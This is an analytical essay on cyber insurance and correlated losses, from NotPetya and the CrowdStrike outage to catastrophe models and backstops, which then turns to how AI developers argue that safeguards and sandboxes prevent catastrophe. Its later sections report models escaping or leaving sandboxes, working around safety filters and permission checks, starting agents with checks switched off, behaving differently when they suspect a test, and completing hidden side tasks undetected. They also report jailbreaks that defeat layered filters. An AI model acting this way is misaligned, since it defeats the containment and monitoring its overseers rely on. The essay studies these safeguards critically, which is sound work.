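On June 27, 2017, attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malicious software that spread between computers by itself and made their data unrecoverable. The US and UK governments later blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was the apparent target, but NotPetya also spread through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

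Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch for the main Windows flaw that the malware exploited. But NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach patched ones, so a company that had missed only a few computers could still lose most of its network.

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Their policies covered all risks, including damage to data, except those they specifically excluded. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

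A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He reasoned that insurers had barely changed the exclusion's wording for many years, even as cyberattacks became common, so Merck could fairly expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

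The dispute was about property policies, which the insurers hadn't priced for an event like this. The industry calls such exposure "silent cyber". An insurer could therefore calculate *p* and *r* perfectly for its cyber policies and still badly misjudge its total loss.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was an accident, so nobody could call it an act of war. Early estimates of the insured losses ranged from $270 million to $1.5 billion. The insurer Coalition estimated $270 million to $960 million (Carrier Management, 2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion (Insurance Journal, *Guy Carpenter*, 2024), and CyberCube, a company that models cyber catastrophes, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion.

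CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage might be the largest loss in about 20 years of "affirmative" cyber insurance, meaning policies that explicitly cover cyber incidents. That record leaves out "silent" cyber losses, which are claimed under policies that don't explicitly cover them. One such claim, Merck's for NotPetya, was close to the top of CyberCube's estimated range of losses for the whole CrowdStrike outage.

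Waiting periods helped limit the losses, because cyber policies usually cover lost business only after the first 8 to 12 hours. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for each hour of downtime and has a 12-hour waiting period. If it recovers in 11 hours, it loses $1.1 million and its insurer pays nothing. If it is down for a week, it loses $16.8 million and its insurer pays $15.6 million. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) reports that 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours.

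The low insured loss is therefore weak evidence about what an attack would cost. CyberCube noted that losses would have been far worse if the update had contained ransomware, since restarting a computer doesn't recover encrypted files.

The outage also shows how a control can reduce ordinary risk while increasing correlated risk. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an insurer requires all 10,000 of its customers to install the same security product. Each customer's chance of a claim falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the correlation between customers' claims rises from 0.05 to 0.2 because they all now depend on one vendor. The insurer expects half as many claims, but the standard deviation of the share of customers who claim rises from 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. A study comparing companies with and without the product would find the 50% reduction but would probably miss the increase in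 correlation, at least until the vendor made a serious mistake.

### Three models of one portfolio

Claims history contains no true catastrophe, so insurers buy models that simulate thousands of possible years. A modeler chooses how often a shared event happens, how many companies it hits and how much each one loses. The result is usually a "1-in-200-year loss", which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad.

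At a conference in 2019, several firms ran their cyber models on the same 46 US companies. RMS (2019), one of the participants, described it as the first such comparison and concluded that the industry had reached no consensus on the likelihood or impact of extreme events. Guy Carpenter later compared three leading models on a portfolio built to represent the whole global market, which collected about $16.6 billion in premiums in 2024:

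| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is larger than the 1-in-200-year losses from the other two models. If insurers held just enough capital to cover Moody's 1-in-200-year loss, they would run out more often than once in 50 years under CyberCube's model.

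The three models' estimates differ mainly because the modelers make different assumptions about how many companies an event would hit and how often one would occur. The estimates are fairly close for mass data theft, which has many precedents. They differ most for a long failure of a major cloud provider, which has never happened. Without precedents, the modelers rely heavily on expert judgment.

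The estimates also change quickly. A year earlier, Guy Carpenter's range for the 1-in-200-year loss was $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The top of the range then rose by more than a third in a year without a catastrophe, partly because companies bought more insurance and partly because the vendors updated their models.

A year without a major cyber event gives insurers some evidence about the risk, as a product manager at the company behind Cyence argues, but very little. The chance of a year without a loss above roughly $25 billion is about 98% according to CyberCube's model and 99.5% according to Cyence's. After 20 such years, the evidence would favor Cyence's model by a factor of only about 1.4. It would take nearly 200 such years to favor it by a factor of 20, and by then neither model would describe the software in use.

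CyberCube's model rated the CrowdStrike outage as a loss that should occur once every two to six years, which implies three to ten events of that size in 20 years. Yet CyberCube thought it might be the largest loss in the past 20 years. This gives some reason to suspect that the model overstates the frequency of medium-sized losses, although the cyber insurance market was much smaller for most of that period, so earlier events would have cost insurers less. The comparison doesn't show whether the model also overstates the frequency of extreme losses.

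### Excluding, selling and sharing the worst losses

Insurers can exclude losses they can't price. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its members to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from their standalone cyber policies. The rule applies to policies that started or renewed on or after March 31, 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion must cover state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Insurers must also specify whether the exclusion applies to computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and policyholder will decide which state was responsible.

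Under these rules, cover for a company in Merck's position would depend on what its policy specified about computers outside Ukraine. The company might also wait a long time to find out whether it was covered, because the US and UK governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. The Merck rulings were about much older wording, so they give little guidance on how a court would read the new exclusions. Insurers are still revising how their policies treat attacks backed by foreign governments, according to *Cyber Solutions for Insurance Professionals*, a National Law Review article on the 2026 market.

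Insurers can also sell the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest on the money they put up, but lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, counted about $800 million of cyber catastrophe bonds by September 2024. That would cover 2% to 4% of the 1-in-200-year losses in Guy Carpenter's comparison.

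Most of the money in the 2024 deals is in bonds whose payouts depend on an insurer's actual losses. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, issued $160 million of these bonds in May for two and a half years and $210 million in September for three years. Hannover Re's one-year, $13.75 million bond instead pays according to how long a major US cloud provider is down. Investors can check the length of an outage much more easily than thousands of claims, but the insurer bears the loss if a catastrophe takes some other form.

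A government could also promise to cover losses above some level. The main argument for such a backstop is that a government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over decades, while an insurer has to have the money ready. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Artzt and deVadoss recount in *Agentic AI and the law* that no insurer in the 1950s would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, and Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

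In 2022 GAO recommended that the US Treasury and CISA assess whether catastrophic cyber risk justified a federal insurance response, and the Treasury asked the public for comments. A dedicated cyber backstop is still a proposal. The existing federal program for terrorism insurance could cover some cyberattacks, but not an accident like the CrowdStrike outage.

One objection to government coverage of the worst cyber losses is that companies and insurers may take less care if taxpayers bear those losses. Another is that nobody knows what to charge for the coverage. If the government covered everything above $20 billion, it would expect to pay about once in 200 years under Moody's model and more than once in 50 years under CyberCube's.

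All of these measures move the risk to someone else. Insurers could also try to reduce it by paying to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Böhme and colleagues describe this proposal but note that no insurer has a reason to go first, since its competitors would benefit equally.

### AI agents and shared weaknesses

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent took more than 600 actions, correcting its mistakes within seconds. It got in by exploiting a flaw that already had a patch and using credentials that nobody had changed. Artzt and deVadoss think this should worry insurers because many companies have the same weaknesses, and an attacker could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of them at once.

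Whether AI makes cyber risk harder to insure depends on how attackers use it. If it makes thousands of separate criminals more productive, *p* rises, and insurers can raise premiums at the next renewal. If one group uses it to attack every company with the same flaw on the same night, *r* rises too. Doubling *r* from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise the standard deviation in the example from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the insurer's claims might not show the change until such an attack happened.

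AI agents can also cause losses without an attacker. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix flaws, and the agent might expose the company's data. Most cyber policies assume a security event such as a break-in, which may not have happened in such a case.

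Insurers have responded to AI risk in opposite ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). In January 2026, the body that drafts much of the standard US policy language released exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Leading cyber insurers have added wording that explicitly covers AI-related incidents, but they often cap this coverage at a fraction of the policy's limit, and some exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers.

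An executive at the broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. Whether it could absorb those claims depends on their size. At $40,000 each, they would also total $400 million, but at $5 million each they would total $50 billion, more than the highest 1-in-200-year loss in Guy Carpenter's comparison.

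Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most did not address AI losses. Property insurers were in much the same position with cyber losses before NotPetya.

Insurers don't seem alarmed by AI so far. Cyber insurance prices were still falling in October 2026, even though JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned that AI has increased cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Jim Williamson, an insurer's chief executive, thinks the media has exaggerated the danger from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that defenders have more of the advantages (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*). He may be right, since defenders can use such models to find flaws first. But falling prices are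 weak evidence for his view, because competition can push them down and insurers base premiums on past claims, none of which came from a large AI-driven attack.

### What claims data can price

Soo Hoo forecast that insurers would build up actuarial data, and for ordinary losses they have. Guy Carpenter's database covers 8.5 million cyber policies, and insurers have used claims to compare customers by email system, unpatched software and other weaknesses. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the frequency and average cost of claims as the main drivers of changes in premiums, and treats recent trends in both as a guide to the coming year's prices. Pricing from recent trends works as long as the coming year resembles the recent past.

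He was wrong to expect the same data to settle how much security is enough. Claims provide little information about the rare years that determine how much capital an insurer needs, and comparisons of controls in ordinary years provide little evidence of how those controls would perform in a catastrophe. Claims records can also miss new causes of loss. AI is second in Allianz's annual ranking of the risks businesses worry about, yet it isn't in the top 20 for insurance claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that confirmed AI losses remain fairly low, but that most insurers aren't set up to track them and often record them under other headings.

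Insurers can reply that their losses have stayed manageable despite decades of warnings. Guy Carpenter's preliminary estimates for two events before the CrowdStrike outage support this. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, hitting about 2,620 organizations and costing insurers about $500 million. A 2024 attack on the payment company Change Healthcare affected about 63,000 organizations but cost insurers only about $50 million. After the CrowdStrike outage, Beazley kept its profit guidance unchanged and the ratings agency Fitch expected no major financial impact on the industry, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A year later, industry sources said in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* that the effect had been negligible, though they also called the outage a "close call".

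The worst modelled cyber losses have precedents elsewhere in insurance. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers roughly $40 billion in 2005, close to CyberCube's figure for a 1-in-200-year cyber loss. Coalition's chief executive, Joshua Motta, didn't expect the CrowdStrike outage or other recent cyber events to cost as much as natural catastrophes routinely do. But property insurers can balance a hurricane in Florida against calm weather in Japan, while a flaw in Windows affects both places on the same day.

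The insurers' record also depends on how much of the damage they agreed to cover. The modeling firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. It expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, and that some of those affected had too little coverage for it or none. Waiting periods, caps and exclusions keep cyber risk insurable partly by leaving companies to bear the rest of their losses.

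## Claims that an AI safeguard prevents catastrophe

An AI developer cannot cap the losses if its model helps someone make a biological weapon, as an insurer can cap its worst losses in a policy, so developers claim instead that their safeguards make such a disaster very unlikely. Some now present this claim as a safety case, a format that safety-critical industries used before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

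*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to help with the harm in question. If the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that safeguards keep people from misusing it.

### Two claims and their evidence

Anthropic offers its most capable Claude model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block most biology research tasks and risky hacking tasks. Claude Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted users get direct access to it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Anthropic wrote that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", and that these safeguards let the company offer the model to all users.

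Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks, separates the biology part of this claim into two dangers. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it decided that version 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Anthropic therefore depends on its filters to guard against known weapons, while its safety argument for new weapons is mainly that the models can't replace those experts.

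The other claim is about containment. Developers train and test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, inside a sandbox meant to cut them off from other computers. OpenAI took up safety cases for training in September 2026. That month it paused tool-using training of its most capable models after an agent got around a network filter, and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Anthropic's evidence on containment comes from sandbox tests, monitoring of its staff's use and outside testers. After the incidents of 2026, it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low rather than very low".

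Both claims assert that the measures in place are enough, which makes them claims of sufficiency in Herley's sense. A single escape refutes the claim that a sandbox holds. The biology claim is harder to refute because it is about probability. A successful attack would be strong evidence against it, but could also be bad luck.

### A safety case built on attackers' time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show to defend the biology claim. Their hypothetical developer argues that its assistant "does not increase risks in class X above some threshold T". They consider attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they define an attempt as more than two weeks of work. Anthropic's CB-2 judgment is about experts, so a case of this kind wouldn't cover it.

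The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A paid red team then tries to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long each member takes. Another team measures how long it takes to open a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results.

These times go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. If *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a successful one, the yearly risk is

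*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below the threshold. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one. This must be a slip, because the list of inputs includes a separate curve for attackers with no assistant.)

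The model represents safeguards only as extra time an attacker must spend. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, which takes 30 days. If getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra half day, the same progress takes 60 days. The risk falls because some people who would have worked for 30 days won't work for 60. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that gets any request past the safeguards, the time drops back to about 30 days for everyone.

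The result also depends on how many attempts people make each year, which nobody has measured. In an invented example, novices make five attempts a year, and each success costs $10 billion. Their chance of success is 1% without the assistant and 1.5% with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is therefore $250 million a year in expected damage, which is below an acceptable limit of $300 million. With ten attempts a year, the uplift is $500 million and the developer shouldn't release the assistant, even though the red team's results are the same.

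Experts have to supply the number of attempts, the damage and the success curves. Clymer and colleagues list only "expert assessment" as evidence for several other parts of the argument, including whether the test requests are representative and whether the model's assumptions are cautious enough. That is understandable, because they wrote a template for a hypothetical developer. They call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, which is also the best defense of FAIR. They add that a developer can't escape the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic numbers, because tests that are too cautious will keep raising false alarms.

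### Uplift limits what a safeguard can remove

A filter on an AI model can remove only the help the model would have given. Suppose an unprotected assistant multiplies attackers' chance of success by *u*. A perfect safeguard returns that chance to its level without the assistant, so it removes a fraction 1 − 1/*u* of the risk.

| Factor by which the unprotected assistant raises attackers' success | Share of the risk that a perfect safeguard removes |
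|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 0% |
| 1.4 | 29% |
| 2.62 | 62% |
| 10 | 90% |

The risk reduction calculated with Clymer and colleagues' model can exceed this limit. The model assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them, so with strong enough safeguards they do worse than people who never had an assistant. A real attacker could give up on the assistant and work without it. A developer shouldn't claim the reduction beyond the limit unless the safeguards also catch people. Reporting users to the police, one of the safeguards in the example, could stop someone who would otherwise have continued alone.

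The middle two values in the table come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a preregistered randomized trial with 153 novices. AI models had already beaten experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but these tests don't show whether a novice can get the right advice from a model and apply it in the lab. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

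Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With 153 participants, these percentages match four of 77 and five of 76, a difference of one person. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI would make novices less likely to succeed, so it would add no risk for a safeguard to remove.

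The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it was too small to detect a moderate effect on completion of the whole sequence. Showing that AI doubles a completion rate of 6.6% requires about 425 people in each group, according to the formula used for security trials.

The estimate for a single task also doesn't give the uplift for a whole project. In a hypothetical project with three independent steps, if AI multiplied the chance of success at each step by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of overall success by about 2.7. At the ends of the estimate's interval, the overall factor would be 0.4 or 18. The completion rates show no sign of such an increase, but only nine people finished.

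More importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic now treats its newer models as able to give novices meaningful help. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one. It would take another trial to show whether the newer models' uplift is large, and developers would probably release better models before researchers published the results.

The newest evidence comes from version 5.2, for which Anthropic had teams of specialists work on two demanding scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4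 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

Those figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they rest on people's guesses about what they or others would have done without it, whereas Hong and colleagues had a comparison group. They also measure written plans, and Anthropic bases its conclusion about CB-2 largely on the plans' weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 used the same reasoning in September, noting that the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. An inability argument like this holds only until a model overcomes those weaknesses.

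How much Anthropic's filters reduce risk also depends on which other models an attacker could use. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker filters, or publishes one that anyone can run at home, people whom Fable turns away can switch to it. Anthropic's filters may then stop nearly all misuse of Fable but hardly change the number of attacks. They would still matter for as long as Fable was better at biology than any unprotected model.

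### Red teams and the people who come after them

The adaptive red team in Clymer and colleagues' example chooses its own methods, earns large sums for success, and can spend months looking for jailbreaks, including on black markets. This is a much harder test than MITRE's replays of known attacks. The developer also avoids training the safeguards on the team's requests, except to patch specific jailbreaks, so that the safeguards don't learn to stop only these testers.

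The safety case requires only that red-team members be more competent on average than individual novices, but the public is far larger than the red team. If 20 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is an 82% chance that none of them will. If 100,000 users each have a 0.01% chance, a hundredth of a tester's, someone will almost certainly find one and can then post it online.

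Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release and commits to fixing them or restricting access within a month if the risk is heading above the threshold. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attempt. That result depends on invented settings, and they accept that a month would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to cause.

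Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. By the 3/*n* bound, the strength of this finding depends on how many serious attempts were made. The finding also covers only the search up to the day of release.

Several safeguards can fail for the same reason. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests and add one filter that checks the question and another that checks the answer. Like the layers of airport security, these safeguards can overlap, and the same way of disguising a harmful request might get past all three. This is quite likely when they are all language models with similar training. Because every customer uses the same model, a successful disguise works everywhere at once, like the shared software flaws that insurers worry about.

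### What a count of blocked requests means

Anthropic publishes figures on how often its filters intervene. When it launched Fable 5, the company said the filters intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. In August 2026 it cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Then, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the second cut started where the first ended, about 9% of the original blocks remain.

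Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. This could well be true, because almost everyone who asks about biology has a harmless reason. Suppose a filter blocks 50,000 requests a day, ten of them from people planning an attack. If a new version blocks 85% fewer, the remaining 7,500 could include all ten or none. The total number of blocks, like the number of viruses that antivirus software catches, is almost no guide to the few cases that matter. To compare the safeguards on those cases, Anthropic would have to run the same set of harmful requests through both versions of the filter.

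The cuts are an exception to Herley's prediction that lists of security measures only grow. A useless password rule wastes a little of each user's time, and the person who wrote it isn't held accountable for that lost time. An overcautious filter drives away paying customers, who complain, and the developer can count every block. Developers are therefore under pressure to remove AI safeguards, which helps eliminate useless ones but could also eliminate useful ones.

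WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked efforts to use its models for malicious purposes, including research that could have led to biological weapons. The report is some evidence that people attempt such misuse. But it doesn't show what share of attempts Anthropic stops, because the company can't count the ones it failed to notice. Research that "could have led to" biological weapons may also include legitimate work.

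The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what is, in FAIR's terms, a failure of coverage, because filters can't protect conversations that bypass them. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the added risk may have been small. Still, a red team that tests only the public version of a model would never find such a gap.

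### Sandboxes that were not isolated

In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their test environment. In each case, people had assumed the environment was isolated, but somebody had misconfigured it. An estimate of how well a correctly configured sandbox resists a clever agent would have been irrelevant, because the sandbox wasn't working as designed. Under FAIR-CAM, this would count as a failure of reliability. A routine check could have caught it, such as an engineer trying to reach an outside computer from inside the sandbox before each run.

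Meta's and Google's cases involved the same outside tester, which shows that companies with separate safety teams can both fail because they hired the same supplier. The two cases are therefore not independent evidence of how often developers' containment fails. Calculating a failure rate from any of these incidents would also require the number of comparable test runs in which agents stayed inside and an estimate of how many escapes nobody noticed.

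Anthropic has since measured how readily its models leave a sandbox. Help Net Security reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. Most of the tasks had no solution inside it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
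| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and chance can't explain it. But it measures how the models behave, not whether a real sandbox is secure. Even a low rate can produce many escapes over enough runs. Suppose 1% of sandboxes have a usable flaw and a model exploits such a flaw 3.1% of the time. If the two are independent, a million runs would lead to about 310 escapes. The true number might be much lower, because ordinary tasks rarely give a model a reason to escape.

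The test has another weakness, similar to that of the airport tests in which screeners recognized the testers' bag. Version 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose the model recognizes 80% of the scenarios as tests and never leaves the sandbox in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it left the sandbox in 15.5% of the scenarios it took to be real. Nobody knows whether the model behaves this way, but the overall rate is consistent with it. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes, as an explicit step, the claim that a model's behavior in the evaluation is representative of its behavior after release.

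Anthropic also monitors how its employees use new models. It found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and in each the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. A rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 cases in every ten million outputs. The count includes only cases the monitoring caught. In tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

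Anthropic ran most of the tests of version 5.1 itself, but outsiders can find things that a developer misses. During external testing of that version, one partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release.

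### Where AI safeguards are easier to study

AI developers have some advantages over a company choosing security controls. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer has a record of every request. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable's users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can search the stored requests for other people who used it. A bank that learns about a new kind of break-in often can't tell whether it has already happened there. A 30-day record would cover only part of an attempt that lasts for months, though, and none of this works for models that people download and run themselves.

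Developers can also replay old attacks against every new version of a filter. They can come close to observing the counterfactual by running two filters on each request and letting the stricter one decide, which shows how each filter would have handled the same request from the same person. The comparison doesn't show how the person would have reacted if the weaker filter had let the request through.

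A developer could test a new safeguard with a randomized trial. Switching off the biology filters for half of all users would be reckless, but the developer could add a protection, such as an identity check, for a randomly chosen half of the accounts that ask about biology, then compare how many accounts in each half obtain forbidden answers. If one account in 100,000 does so without the check and the check halves that rate, the trial needs about 6.3 million accounts in each half to detect the difference. Very few organizations outside the technology industry could run an experiment of that size.

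Such a trial still measures forbidden answers rather than attacks, which makes AI safeguards harder to study than ordinary controls. Microsoft could measure the effect of MFA because attackers took over millions of accounts, and insurers learn from the claims they pay. An AI developer has to show that a safeguard prevents an event that must never happen, but can collect data only on the steps before it. Clymer and colleagues try to connect those steps with an uplift model, using expert judgment where data is missing.

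The models also change faster than evidence can accumulate. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and replaced it with Fable 5.2 after 69 days. By the 3/*T* bound, 69 days without a catastrophe show only that the rate of catastrophes was below about 16 a year. A weaker model's record adds little, since people had less to gain from misusing it. ASD could reasonably expect patching to help in 2014 because it had helped in 2011, but a filter's success with last year's model is weaker evidence that it will work this year if the new model can answer questions that the old one couldn't.

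### What result would cross the line

Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's judgments but agrees that version 5.2 falls short of CB-2. He objects that "we need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides afterward whether the improvement matters. He doubts that this method would give warning before a model overcomes the remaining weaknesses. Asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold is the test that Herley proposed for managers.

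The threshold has changed from AI that could "significantly help" people who want to develop new weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web points out that, according to the company's own risk report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model that made each existing expert three times as productive might be very dangerous without replacing any of them.

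Anthropic has a fair case. A threshold that any useful biology model would cross gives no guidance about when to act, and a company that learns more about a danger should refine its definitions. Anthropic also kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so its conclusion about CB-2 didn't lead it to remove protection against known weapons. But readers need to check whether a safety claim still means what it meant last year. They should also check whether the argument for it has gradually weakened. Anthropic presents its argument about misalignment as a list of changes since the previous report, and Mowshowitz fears that an argument presented this way could stay in use after it is no longer credible, because each change looks too small to matter.

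A company's claim that it hasn't crossed a threshold is easier to dispute when the threshold includes a number. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of the company's own AI research, and Anthropic wrote that it did not believe version 5.2 had this effect. A few days earlier, METR had estimated the speed-up inside the company at 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). Mowshowitz argued that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling on that evidence, although the estimate was for a slightly more advanced internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed. Mowshowitz can't make the same argument about CB-2 because he doesn't know what result would count as crossing it.
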